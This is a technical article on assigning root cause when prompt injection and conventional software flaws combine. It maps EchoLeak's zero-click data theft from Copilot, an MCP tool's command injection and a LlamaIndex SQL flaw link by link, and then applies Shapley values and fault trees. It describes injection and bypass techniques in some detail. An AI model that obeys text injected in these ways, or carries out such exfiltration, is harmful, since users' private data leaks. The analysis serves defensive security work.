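# Attributing root cause in exploit chains that combine prompt injection with conventional software flaws

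## Prompt injection, conventional flaws and the records that count them

Prompt injection is an attack in which a large language model follows text supplied by an attacker as if it were an instruction. On its own this may do little harm, such as making a customer-service chatbot write a rude poem. The harm grows when the surrounding software passes the model's output to something that acts on it, such as a web browser or an operating system, and an ordinary programming error lets the output do more there than it should. An exploit chain is the ordered series of steps, called links, by which an attacker's input leads to a security harm. A mixed chain needs both a prompt injection and a conventional flaw, meaning an error that also occurs in software without language models.

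When an exploit chain combines prompt injection with a conventional software flaw, the vulnerability record may have room for only one of the two causes. The choice of cause affects the reported share of vulnerabilities in language-model products that come from the model's behaviour rather than the code around it. That share may also differ depending on whether an analyst sorts the same cases by entry point (where the attacker's text first gets in), fix location (the component that somebody changed, or would have to change, to stop the attack) or impact (the resulting harm).

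### How outside text becomes an instruction

An application built on a language model usually sends the model a prompt that combines the developer's instructions, the user's question and anything the application has fetched to help with the answer, such as a web page or an email. *CWE-1427*, the entry for prompt injection in a catalogue of software weaknesses that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, gives the example of a web tool that explains the difference between two types of weakness. The user enters two identifiers, the program inserts them into a prewritten prompt, and the model's reply appears on the page. An attacker enters an identifier followed by an instruction to forget the task and write a pirate poem, and the model complies. The program encodes the reply before displaying it, so the browser cannot treat it as code, and the attack does no harm beyond producing the poem.

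MITRE fixes the example by checking that each field contains only the letters CWE, a hyphen and digits. This works because identifiers, unlike emails, have a fixed format. No program can filter out every sentence in an email that a model might take for an instruction.

The deeper difficulty is how the model processes its prompt. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains it by comparison with the older attack. In SQL injection, text that an attacker types into a web form becomes part of a database command. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the values to the database separately so that it never interprets a value as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces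 of words) and predicts the next token, and nothing in that process distinguishes instructions from data.

Developers can make the attack harder by training a model to give some text priority, marking outside content as data, or running a detector over it. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one, and thinks it is quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that a less privileged outsider can trick into acting for them. MITRE is more hopeful, and rates sanitising user-controlled input as highly effective. That rating suits the identifier example better than free text, where an attacker can keep rephrasing a blocked sentence.

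Developers can usually fix an SQL injection by repairing the line of code that caused it, but they can seldom repair the model after a prompt injection, so they change something near it, such as a permission, a check on the output or a display setting. This complicates attribution because the log of code changes then shows an ordinary software repair, even though the attack began with a prompt injection.

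### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the injected text into the application. In an indirect one, the text arrives in content that the model reads while working for someone else. An older edition of *LLM01*, published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that issues security guidance, makes much the same distinction. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. Without directly using the recruiter's system, a candidate hides a sentence in the CV that tells the model to approve the application, and the recruiter never sees it.

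The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and for some months researchers assumed that the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker is someone else. They described malicious text placed on a web page for a search to retrieve, emailed to an assistant that processes mail, or copied from the attacker's site by a user who pastes it into a chatbot without reading it. They also tested the attack on real products, including Bing Chat, which could then read the open page from a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. Instructions on the page that were invisible to the user changed the chatbot's behaviour.

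Greshake and colleagues sorted attacks by threat (information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware and so on) rather than by technique, because they expected techniques to change. The field's first taxonomy was therefore, in effect, a classification by impact. It served its purpose, but developers cannot use it to identify which component to repair.

### From output to harm

A model's output is only text until another component uses it. The operation where the harm happens is called the sink. In the examples from OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an application may pass model output to a system shell as a command, to a browser as a script, to a database as a query, or into a file path. Many applications also give the model tools, which are functions that the surrounding program runs when the model's output contains a call to them. David C equates the resulting exposure with the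 worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. MITRE likewise says the consequences depend entirely on context, ranging from offensive language to code execution.

Most of the errors at these sinks are old. In command injection, a program builds an operating-system command from outside text without neutralising the characters that have special meaning to the shell, so an attacker can add a command through that text. In cross-site scripting, a website inserts outside text into a page without encoding it, and the visitor's browser runs the text as a script. With missing access control, a program carries out a request without checking whether the requester is allowed to make it. These flaws can all occur without a language model, but a model gives attackers another way to exploit them, so OWASP advises developers to treat the model like any other user and validate what it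 sends.

### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and the lists

In security catalogues, a weakness is a type of error, such as a missing authorisation check. A vulnerability is an instance of one or more weaknesses in a particular product that an attacker can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. This official definition, which MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* repeats, allows a vulnerability to have more than one cause. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* calls a sequence of weaknesses that follow from one another a chain, and equates the "primary" weakness, the initial error that exposes the later ones, with the root cause. In the standard example, which involves no language model, a program miscalculates a number that is too large for its storage, so it reserves too little memory and then writes past the end of that memory. Both errors are weaknesses, whereas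 the impact is what an attacker gains. MITRE warns that vulnerability descriptions often give only the impact, in phrases such as "execute malicious code".

The three relevant public lists record different things. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) has one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers, and many of them are the suppliers of the affected products, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024). CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is MITRE's catalogue of more than 900 weakness types, which analysts attach to CVE records to state the root cause. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks broad categories of risk, numbered LLM01 to LLM10, as a guide for people who build and defend such products. These categories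 are of different kinds. Prompt injection is an attack method, sensitive information disclosure is a harm, and improper output handling is a coding error, so one incident can belong under all three.

MITRE added CWE-1427 only in November 2024, and earlier records carry other labels unless somebody has since revised them. A rise in records labelled CWE-1427 would therefore partly reflect the label's introduction. According to MITRE, nobody was mapping root causes accurately at scale as of March 2024, which also affects any count based on these records.

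### Two short cases

The following cases are simplified, but both follow patterns that OWASP describes.

An email assistant summarises a user's inbox. One message, from a stranger, contains instructions for the model to find a confidential detail in the other messages and put it into the web address of an image. The model writes a summary that includes the image link. When the mail program displays the summary, it loads the image without any click from the user, and that request delivers the detail to the attacker's server. One defect is that the model acted on a stranger's text, and another is that the mail program fetches images from any address in the model's output. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP widened its output-handling category in 2026 to cover displays that fetch outside resources in this way.

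In the other case, a programming assistant reads a file from a public code repository. Text in the file directs the model to call a search tool with a search term that contains an attacker's command. The tool pastes the term into a shell command without sanitising it, and the shell runs the attacker's command. Here too, the model followed text that it should have treated as data, and a developer had made a conventional error, command injection, which textbooks have explained how to fix for decades.

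Suppose an analyst enters both cases in a table with a single column for "cause". If the analyst writes "prompt injection" each time, the model-specific share is 100%. If the analyst instead writes the image loading and the unsafe shell command, it is 0%. Both tables are accurate but incomplete, because each omits a defect without which the attack would have failed.

MITRE illustrates CWE-1427, its entry for prompt injection, with four real vulnerabilities. It labels two of them as chains and names a second, conventional weakness for each. One lets an attacker make a server fetch any web address, and the other, in a library, lets an attacker run code. A third example, a business dashboard, also lets an attacker run arbitrary code, but its short description names only the prompt injection. Someone counting conventional flaws from these descriptions would therefore include the library and miss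 the dashboard, although both let an attacker run code.

### Who uses the share

MITRE argues that accurate root causes show industry and government where investment, policy and practice can remove whole classes of vulnerability. Knowing the share of model-specific cases would help in the same way. For example, a hypothetical share of 1% could lead to different priorities than a share of 40%.

If prompt injection's share were 1%, a development team would do best to spend its money on methods it already knows, such as code review, output encoding and access checks. If it were 40%, the team would have reason to redesign the product, especially by limiting what the model can do after reading outside text. David C relays the rule that a model processing information from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. A company buying such a product could rely on its usual security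 questionnaire in the first case. In the second, it would want to see injection tests, each run several times because a model can respond differently to the same input, and repeated after every change of model.

Researchers have to choose between work on models that keep instructions and data apart and work on tools that trace model output to dangerous sinks. Policymakers would read a figure of 1% as a sign that existing software security rules cover most of the problem, and 40% as a case for separate standards and testing. Changing only the counting rule could move a set of mixed chains from one figure towards the other, so each group needs to know the rule before it acts on the number.

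A low share would also be weak evidence of low risk. For its 2026 list, published in August, OWASP checked its vote among practitioners against incident data for the first time. ReversingLabs, a security vendor, cites Steve Wilson, the OWASP project's founder and co-chair, as saying that the team gathered records of 7,714 incidents and built classifiers, which could sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. According to Invicti, the vote carried three-quarters of the weight in the final ranking and the data one quarter. Practitioners put prompt injection first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that it would have missed the top ten on raw incidents alone.

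OWASP attributes the low count to teams fighting injection hard, so that fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but the low count alone cannot confirm it. The public record is also incomplete. According to the security policy newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA told federal agencies in August 2026 that CVE is not a comprehensive list of vulnerabilities. Classification could also lower the count. If a classifier files each incident under one heading, a mixed chain that begins with an injection can be filed under excessive agency or information disclosure and not counted as an injection.

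## Mapping an exploit chain link by link

An analyst who must file an incident under one heading should first write out the whole chain, so that colleagues can check the heading against it. A useful record has one row per link, listing who controls the input, which component acts on it, which security rule that component breaks, who owns the component, and what change would stop the attack at that point. The analyst leaves the root cause out of this record, because several links are often necessary for the attack and choosing among them takes further tests.

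### What goes in each row

An attacker's control over the input can vary along the chain. Attackers choose every character of an email they send. Once a model has read the email, they may influence only the gist of its answer, although a well-written injection can make the model copy an exact string into a command. The analyst should note which kind of control the attacker had, because exploiting many conventional flaws requires exact characters.

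Component names should be as narrow as the evidence allows, because "the assistant" may cover a search system, a detector, a model, an output filter and a web page, which different teams may maintain. The owner is whoever can change the component, such as the model's developer, the product's vendor, the maintainer of a free library or the customer's administrator.

A sentence with "should" works well for stating the rule a link breaks, such as "the mail program should not contact outside servers without the user's consent". Some links break no rule. For example, accepting a stranger's email is a mail server's ordinary work, so the analyst writes "none" to show that this link contains no weakness.

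The last entry is a hypothetical change, which the analyst should keep separate from the owner's actual repair and check for gaps. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compares developers' repairs with those of automated repair tools. In LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to data, the program ran database queries written by the model, which an attacker could use to create files on the server. A repair tool blocked dangerous keywords in the model's output, but this also rejected harmless queries containing a word such as "attach". The developers instead configured the database to refuse the dangerous operations. In the chat interface ChuanhuChatGPT, a repair tool encoded web code in the usual message path, but messages on another path still reached the screen untouched. The developers' repair cleaned every message at the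 point of display. In both cases the better change was at the sink, so "filter the model's output" is an incomplete entry unless it also states what the filter would miss and what it would wrongly block.

### EchoLeak: from an email to an image request

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could extract private data from Copilot by sending one email, an attack the group called EchoLeak. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May and published the vulnerability as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June, with no evidence that anyone had exploited it. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account. Reddy and Gujral (2025) divide the attack into finer steps in *EchoLeak*, using public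 material and without reproducing the attack.

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the user's mail, files and chats for passages related to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. Outsiders cannot query Copilot, but they can send text that the search will find. The researchers wrote a long email covering many workplace topics so that part of it would match whatever the employee asked. They worded its instructions as if for the human recipient, and Microsoft's injection detector let the email through. When the employee later asked an ordinary question, the software added both the email and internal material to the prompt. The model then followed the email's instructions, picked out the most sensitive detail in its prompt and wrote it into a web address.

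Microsoft had programmed Copilot to remove links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed an alternative way of writing them. A link written that way could leak the private detail if the employee clicked it. To remove the need for a click, the researchers had the model present the address as an image, since browsers load images automatically. The page's content security policy, a list of domains from which the browser may load images, blocked the attacker's server. But the list included a Microsoft Teams domain with a service that fetches outside addresses on request. The browser contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server with the private detail in the address.

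The record for this version of the attack has seven links.

| Link | Who controls the input | Component that acts | Rule broken | Owner | Change that would stop the attack here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Email arrives | Attacker | Mail service | None | Microsoft and the customer | Refuse mail from outsiders |
| 2. Detector passes the email | Attacker | Injection detector | Injected instructions should not reach the model | Microsoft | Better detection, which rewording may defeat |
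| 3. Search adds the email to the prompt | Employee (question) and attacker (email) | Copilot's search | Outside text should not mix with private data | Microsoft | Use internal sources only, unless the user asks for others |
| 4. Model writes private data into an address | Attacker, through the email | Language model | Outside text should not direct the use of private data | OpenAI (model) and Microsoft (its use) | No reliable change to the model alone |
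| 5. Filter leaves the address in the answer | Attacker, through the model | Output filter | Answers should not contain links to outside sites | Microsoft | Permit only listed kinds of content |
| 6. Browser requests the image | Attacker, through the model | Copilot's page and its security policy | Displaying an answer should not send data out | Microsoft | Load no images from addresses that the model wrote |
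| 7. Teams passes on the request | Attacker, through the model | Teams fetching service | The service should not contact arbitrary sites | Microsoft (Teams) | Restrict the destinations |

Ravia calls link 4 an "LLM scope violation" and considers it central to the attack. He compares it to a program with few rights using a more privileged program to reach protected files, which is close to David C's confusable deputy. Ravia also describes the chain as a mixture of traditional vulnerabilities, such as bypassing the content security policy, and AI-specific ones. The table supports this description, since links 5 to 7 concern filtering, page configuration and a web service.

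The entries under "change" are judgements, and nobody outside Microsoft has tested them on Copilot. Reddy and Gujral drew up a similar grid of defences and steps. They expect strictly separating outside text from the rest of the prompt to prevent the scope violation, but mark the same defence as failing against the automatic leak. Both cannot be true in this chain, because without the violation there is no private detail to leak. They also refer to "our tests" when explaining the grid, but say elsewhere that they ran no experiments.

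Microsoft's record is little help. Its description, reproduced in a public vulnerability database as GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), consists of one sentence, in which Microsoft states that "AI command injection" in Copilot lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. A tag identifies Copilot as a service that runs only on Microsoft's servers, so customers had no old and new versions of the code to compare. Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Part of the gap comes from a setting called scope, which records whether the harm extends beyond the authority of the flawed component. Microsoft's scorers decided that it did and the US analysts decided that it did not, but neither group listed the components it had in mind.

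Reddy and Gujral mention two changes: an option to keep outside communications out of Copilot's answers in some contexts, and the removal of certain links and images from incoming content. They rely on public reports for both. It is therefore uncertain where EchoLeak was fixed, even though the rest of the chain is unusually well documented.

### A tool call that ends in a shell command

*GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf* (2025), a GitHub security advisory copied into OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in a small server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which language models call external tools. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54994* (2025) gives the CVE number for the same flaw. One of the server's tools reports which program is using a given network port. It inserts the port number argument into a shell command without neutralising special characters, which is a command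 injection flaw.

The advisory describes an attacker who tricks a model "through prompt injection (and other techniques and attack vectors)" into calling the tool with such an argument. It doesn't specify a source for the injected text, but a similar case suggests a possible one. Tenable's *CVE-2025-53107* describes the same type of flaw in an MCP server for Git, where the injected text could be in the project's change logs and take effect when a user asks the model to read them.

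| Link | Who controls the input | Component that acts | Rule broken | Owner | Change that would stop the attack here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model reads the injected text and proposes a tool call | Attacker | Language model and the program that runs it (the client) | Outside text should not choose tools or arguments | Developers of the model and the client | No tool calls after reading outside text |
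| 2. Client sends the call, perhaps after the user approves it | Attacker, through the model | Client, and possibly the user | A call should match what the user wants | Client's developer | Show the full argument and require approval |
| 3. Server accepts the argument | Whoever makes the call | Server's argument check | A port should be a number | Server's maintainer | Reject anything else |
| 4. Tool pastes the argument into a command | Whoever makes the call | Tool's code | Data should not become part of a command | Server's maintainer | Pass the command and its arguments separately |

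The advisory's author recommends changing link 4 to use a function that sets the command in advance and takes the arguments as a separate list. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection in a similar way. The advisory lists version 0.0.13 as the first fixed release.

Link 3 is easy to overlook because the advisory does not discuss it. The quoted code declares that the port must be a number. If the server enforces this declaration before the tool runs, it will reject text containing shell characters, and the attack described in the advisory will fail. Otherwise, the text will reach the shell. An analyst can test this on an isolated machine by sending the vulnerable version a harmless argument that is not a number. The result matters for the whole case, which has a severity score of 9.3, because an attack that fails at link 3 would leave unsafe code in the tool but no way to exploit it through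 this argument.

### Would the attack work without the model?

Once a chain is written down, the first step in sorting it is to ask whether the attack could succeed with no model in the path. Ma and colleagues base their definition of an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability on this idea, requiring that exploitation involve a language model. Across 2,888 records, their reviewers located the attacker's point of entry and traced the input through model outputs, tool calls and application code to the vulnerable operation. They then judged whether each case met the definition, and left it out of the model-dependent group when the evidence was insufficient.

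CVE-2024-11394, a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library for running language models, can be exploited without the model generating any text. When the library loads a malicious model file, it runs the attacker's code. The error is an old one, unsafe loading of data from an untrusted source, though a count based on product names would include it among AI vulnerabilities.

EchoLeak needed the model because only the model brought the private detail and the attacker's address together. An outsider could not question Copilot, and an outsider who called the Teams service directly would have had no private detail to put into the address. The automatic version also needed the gap in the filter and the route through Teams, which makes it a mixed chain.

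Any program that can connect to the server can call the port tool directly, without the model, and send it the same argument. The server would apply the same checks, if any, and the shell would receive the same command. The model is therefore one route to an ordinary command injection, and the flaw would remain even if every model stopped obeying injected text.

The result changes if the question is about a particular attacker. The package's name ends in "stdio", an MCP arrangement in which the client starts the server on the user's own computer and exchanges messages with it there. Someone who can call that server directly can usually run commands on the computer already, so they gain little from the flaw. A stranger on the internet, whose only access is through text the model might read, needs the model to exploit the flaw. The advisory's severity score assumes a network attacker with no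 privileges, which fits the stranger or a server that somebody has made reachable over a network.

The record should state separately whether a particular attacker needs the model and whether the vulnerability as a whole depends on it, since the two answers can differ and both be correct. For a particular attacker, the analyst names the attacker's starting access, then asks whether that attacker could cause the same harm without the model. For the vulnerability as a whole, the model counts as necessary only if every known route passes through it. By this rule, the model is necessary for EchoLeak but not for the port tool, although one route to the port tool does depend on it.

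Ma and colleagues may draw the line elsewhere. They treat exploitation as involving the model if it depends on a model choosing a tool or constructing its arguments. Their example is CVE-2025-5273, in another MCP server. An analyst who found that calling that server directly had the same effect would classify it differently. Such cases could be common, since most MCP tools are ordinary functions that a program can call without a model. A study should therefore state whether its reviewers tried the direct call.

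Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, read the port tool's advisory as a sequence from attacker-controlled prompt to tool argument to execution, to show how OWASP's risk categories combine. The sequence serves that purpose and accurately describes one route, but treating it as the only route would make the model seem necessary to the exploit.

### How a badly drawn map misleads

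Merging links hides possible repairs. Ravia counts three vulnerabilities in the main EchoLeak chain (the injection, the gap in the link filter and the way around the security policy), while the table above has seven links. His count suits a report on what the researchers had to defeat. Someone deciding where to fix the chain needs the search and the Teams service on separate rows, because a change to either would have stopped the automatic leak. An analyst who is told only that "Copilot leaked data" sees one component and will probably blame it.

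An analyst can also split a chain into too many links. The EchoLeak email told the model not to mention the email in its answer, and Reddy and Gujral list this among the attack steps. The instruction made the leak harder for the victim to notice, but the data would have leaked without it. A step the attack doesn't need belongs in a note beside the chain, where it can still help investigators.

Removing the click from an exploit can change which other steps it needs. EchoLeak had three versions. One required the employee to click a link, and another, which went through a SharePoint service, required them to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. The Teams version required neither. All three used the injection and the gap in the link filter, but the version with the clicked link did not need the browser to load an image. Closing the Teams route would have stopped the automatic leak but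 left the clickable one working, so an analyst who merges the versions may record a repair as complete when it covers only one of them. Even the Teams version needed the employee to ask Copilot something, although almost any question would do.

The port tool raises a similar problem. The advisory describes the impact as "user initiated" but scores the flaw as requiring no user interaction. Many MCP clients ask the user to approve each tool call. If the client shows the whole argument, a careful user may be able to stop the attack. If it shows only the tool's name, approval adds little protection, and if the user has switched approvals off, there is no prompt. The analyst should record which case applied, since the same server can be part of different chains in different clients.

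Analysts often leave insecure defaults out of an exploit chain because everyone on the project is used to them. By default, Copilot searched outside emails and internal files together, and the chat page loaded images automatically. An analyst who lists only the attacker's actions will omit both. Windows Central's headline, *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, blames the defaults, which could suggest that customers had configured the product carelessly. Ravia says that, to his knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. If he is right, the default configuration belongs in the record as a link that Microsoft owned. If an administrator can now exclude outside mail but chooses not to, the record would need to name both Microsoft and the administrator as owners of that link.

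Maps can also stop at the injection. Microsoft's sentence on EchoLeak mentions the injection and the disclosure but omits the filter, the image and Teams. A year later, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) described a different flaw the same way, with command injection as the error and disclosure as the result. Like MITRE's short description of the business dashboard, neither includes the steps in between. The analyst should enter "unknown" for these middle links, because "none" would present a gap in the documentation as a finding about the software.

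The opposite error is to start the map at the sink. Shifat and colleagues examined GitHub advisories for software connected with language models and found that the structured fields record the error in the code but have no place for the model's involvement. In the port tool's advisory, for example, the free text describes the prompt injection, while the structured fields identify the package, the severity and the command injection. Analysts who work from the fields alone will miss the route through the model.

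An analyst can quickly check a data-theft chain for missing links by looking in the record for three conditions that together make such theft possible: access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. The software developer Simon Willison identifies these conditions in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a blog post on Ravia's report. A map of EchoLeak that ends at link 4 contains the first two but no way to send data out, so the analyst knows to keep looking.

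### A blank record

The upper table describes the case as a whole, and the lower one has a row for each link in the chain. The evidence column distinguishes test observations from reports by a discoverer or vendor and from the analyst's inferences.

| Case | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier, product and version | |
| Attacker and starting access | |
| Harm to the victim | |
| Human actions that the attack needs | |
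| Could this attacker cause the same harm without the model? (yes, no, untested) | |
| Other routes to the same flaw, with and without the model | |
| Repair that the owner made, and in which component | |

| Link | Who controls the input | Component that acts | Rule broken (or "none", or "unknown") | Owner | Change that would stop the attack here | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. | | | | | | |
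| 2. | | | | | | |
| 3. | | | | | | |
| 4. | | | | | | |

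## Testing which link is the root cause

A finished map of the chain may show that several links were necessary, but the analyst's form has room for only one root cause. The analyst can choose by removing links one at a time, sharing credit among them, looking for the smallest repair, asking which component broke a rule, or checking what the developer changed. These tests can give different answers for the same chain, so two careful analysts may disagree without either making a mistake.

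The LlamaIndex file-creation flaw, CVE-2024-12911, suits a comparison because its chain is short. The flaw is in the library's JSONalyze query engine, which answers questions about structured data by running queries written by the model in SQLite, a small database program. An attacker's text can lead the model to write a query that attaches a new database file, which SQLite then creates. The official record, MITRE's *SQL Injection in run-llama/llama_index* (2025), calls this "SQL injection via prompt injection", which covers both links. Below, "the injection" means that the model wrote the query the attacker wanted, and "the database flaw" means that the engine let SQLite carry out any operation in that query.

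Some of the tests also depend on how many routes the attacker has. In a hypothetical second version of the product, the developer has added a tool that pastes the model's output into a shell command without sanitizing it. This "shell flaw" gives the injected text another way to create the same file.

### Removing one link at a time

The removal test asks whether the attack would fail if one link had behaved properly and everything else had stayed the same. To remove the injection, the analyst supposes that the model reads the attacker's text but still writes only the query that the user's question needs. The model itself stays, because the engine can't work without one. SQLite then reads some data and no file appears. To remove the database flaw, the analyst supposes that SQLite doesn't let queries attach files. The model still writes the malicious query, but the query fails. The attack fails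 in both cases, so both links pass the test.

The database half of this result is easy to check by experiment. Ma and colleagues replayed the same malicious outputs against the vulnerable and repaired versions of each product, and kept as tests only those that worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the repaired one. The injection half takes more work to check, because one run in which the injection fails doesn't show that it always will.

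Removing any necessary link in a mixed chain stops the attack, so the removal test can rule out unnecessary links but can't identify which necessary link is the root cause. The same problem occurs in conventional software. MITRE's *Chains and Composites* defines a composite as a combination of weaknesses that is exploitable only when all of them are present at once, so eliminating any one stops the attack. In its example, an attacker tricks a program into following a link to the wrong file, which requires a predictable file name, loose permissions and a gap in timing. MITRE adds that two code scanners may report different parts of one chain and both be correct.

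The result changes once the product has the shell tool. If the developer repairs only the shell flaw or only the database flaw, the attacker uses the other. Only the injection now passes the removal test. By this test alone, neither programming error was a cause, although the attacker needed at least one of them to create the file.

Theories of causation have long dealt with cases like this, where either of two events would have been enough. In *Actual causality in fault trees*, Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026) apply three versions of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory, the best-known formal one, to system failures. They prove that in two of the versions, every member of every combination of failures that actually occurred counts as a cause. If an attacker had used both the database and the shell, both flaws would be causes under those two versions, even though removing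 only one would have changed nothing.

Hana Chockler and Halpern turned the removal test into a scale in *Responsibility and blame*. A cause has a degree of responsibility of 1 if changing it alone would have prevented the outcome. Otherwise, the degree falls with the number of other changes needed first. The injection scores 1 in both versions of the product. In the second version, the database flaw scores 1/2 because fixing it would have prevented the outcome only if the shell tool had been fixed too. With ten unsafe tools, each would score 1/10. These scores don't add up to 1, so an analyst can't use them to divide a case between "model-specific" and "conventional".

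### Sharing the credit

Shapley values do add up to the total. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among players who contribute differently. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes the Shapley value as a player's average marginal contribution, meaning what the player adds on joining the others. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that researchers already use it to distribute blame in causal models.

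An analyst can apply the Shapley value to an exploit chain by treating each defect as a player. Starting from a product with no defects, the analyst adds them one at a time until the attack becomes possible, and repeats this for every possible order. A defect's credit is the fraction of orders in which adding it makes the attack possible.

An injection and a database flaw can be added in two orders. In either order, the attack becomes possible when the second one is added, so the second one gets the credit. Each is second in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2.

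With the shell tool added there are three defects and six orders.

| Order in which the defects appear | Defect that makes the attack possible |
|---|---|
| Injection, database, shell | Database |
| Injection, shell, database | Shell |
| Database, injection, shell | Injection |
| Database, shell, injection | Injection |
| Shell, injection, database | Injection |
| Shell, database, injection | Injection |

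The injection gets credit in four of the six orders, or 2/3. The database flaw and the shell flaw each get credit in one order, or 1/6.

The general case needs no table. Suppose the product has k alternative sinks, any of which is enough once the model obeys the attacker. The injection makes the attack possible in every order except those in which it comes first, because in all the others at least one sink is already waiting for it. There are k + 1 defects, and each is equally likely to come first, so the injection comes first in 1/(k + 1) of the orders. Its credit is the rest:

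injection = 1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1)

The sinks are interchangeable, so they split the remaining 1/(k + 1) equally and each gets 1/(k(k + 1)). With five sinks, the injection gets 5/6 and each sink gets 1/30. With ten, the injection gets 10/11, about 91%, and each sink gets less than 1%.

The injection's credit therefore grows as a product gains unsafe tools that lead to the same harm, although the model obeys injected text no more readily than before. A tool that checks its arguments properly gets zero credit because adding it never makes the attack possible, whatever the order. This growth makes sense in that a model that resisted the injection would close all ten routes, while repairing one tool closes only one. But credit is an awkward measure of fault. A developer who writes ten unsafe tools instead of one has made ten errors, yet the tools' combined credit falls from 1/2 to 1/11.

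The shares depend on how the analyst divides the chain into players. If one team maintains all the tools and the analyst treats their code as a single player, the injection and the tool code are both necessary and get 1/2 each, however many tools there are. Adding tools as separate players raises the injection's share, but splitting the chain into more necessary links lowers it, because n necessary links get 1/n each. Ravia's count of three vulnerabilities in the automatic EchoLeak attack would give the injection 1/3. In the longer record above, six links break a rule, so the model's link would get 1/6. Some formal definitions of cause also depend on how the analyst models the chain. Caltais and colleagues found that two fault trees that fail under exactly the same combinations of events can still have different causes, because some definitions take account of the steps in between.

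Analysts also have to define the harm the same way. If the harm is "data leaks without a click", EchoLeak needed the prompt injection, the gap in the link filter and the bypass of the browser's security policy, so each gets 1/3. If the harm is "data leaks", the version with a clickable link is enough, so the bypass gets zero and the other two get 1/2 each. Anyone who can connect to the port tool's server can attack it without a model, so the command injection gets all the credit. If the analyst considers only a stranger who must go through the model, the prompt injection gets half.

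A simpler score would avoid some of this arithmetic but lose information. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) discusses an example with three players in which players 1 and 3 together, or players 2 and 3 together, can be responsible for the outcome. This matches an attack with one injection and two sinks, where player 3 is the injection. A score based only on the size of the smallest such group each player belongs to gives all three players 1/2, even though player 3 belongs to both groups. The Shapley value reflects both memberships, so it is the better measure of how much an attack depends on each defect, but it doesn't reflect what a repair costs or whose job it was.

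### Looking for the smallest fix

Engineers in fields such as aerospace and nuclear power use diagrams called fault trees to work out how a system can fail. The engineer puts the failure at the top and joins the contributing events below it, with an OR where any one of them is enough and an AND where all must happen. A cut set is a group of basic events that together produce the failure, and it is minimal if no smaller group within it would.

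Caltais and colleagues illustrate this with a real lock in Utrecht that an operator opens for migrating fish. Members of the public watch an underwater camera online and ring a virtual doorbell when they see fish. The operator can also watch the camera. In the simplified tree, the lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the operator fail to act. The minimal cut sets are the electricity failure alone, and the public and operator failures together. The electricity and public failures together are also a cut set, but not a minimal one, because the electricity failure alone is enough.

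An analyst can find the smallest fixes by putting "the attack fails" at the top of the tree and using repairs as the basic events. The original LlamaIndex chain has two smallest fixes, one for the injection and one for the database flaw. The tree for the product with the shell tool has the same shape as the one for the lock. Its smallest fixes are to stop the injection or to repair both the database flaw and the shell flaw. Someone who blames the flaw whose fix needs the fewest repairs will find a tie in the original chain, but will blame the injection once there are two sinks.

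The fix with the fewest parts may not be available, since nobody can reliably make a model ignore injected text. The developer could get the same effect by changing the program around the model, for example by withholding tools after the model has read outside text. This would block both routes but make the product less useful. The changed component would be neither the model nor a sink, so the test is better for finding where to break a chain than for finding which component was defective.

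Repairing the sinks is difficult too, because the developer has to find all of them and any unsafe tool added later will reopen the attack. Listing every minimal fix also guards against a partial repair, such as closing only the Teams route in EchoLeak.

If the fault tree has "the attack succeeds" as its top event instead, and the defects as its basic events, it has two minimal cut sets, the injection plus the database flaw and the injection plus the shell flaw. According to Caltais and colleagues, analysts treat each minimal cut set as a potential root cause and all its members as causes. By that convention, the root cause of a mixed chain is a combination of defects, which doesn't fit on a form with one space for the cause.

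### Asking which component broke a rule

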